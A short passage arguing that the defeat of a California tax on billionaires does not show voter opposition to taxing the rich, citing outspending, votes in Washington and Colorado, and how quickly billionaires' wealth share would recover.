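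Opponents of the California tax outspent supporters by ten to one, so its defeat does not clearly show that voters oppose taxing the rich. In the same year, Washington voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters approved higher rates on high incomes. Even if the California tax had passed, a single payment would have done little to counter wealth condensation. If billionaires' share of wealth grew at the same rate as the share of the richest 1% of Americans has since 1989, it would recover from a 5% loss in about five years.
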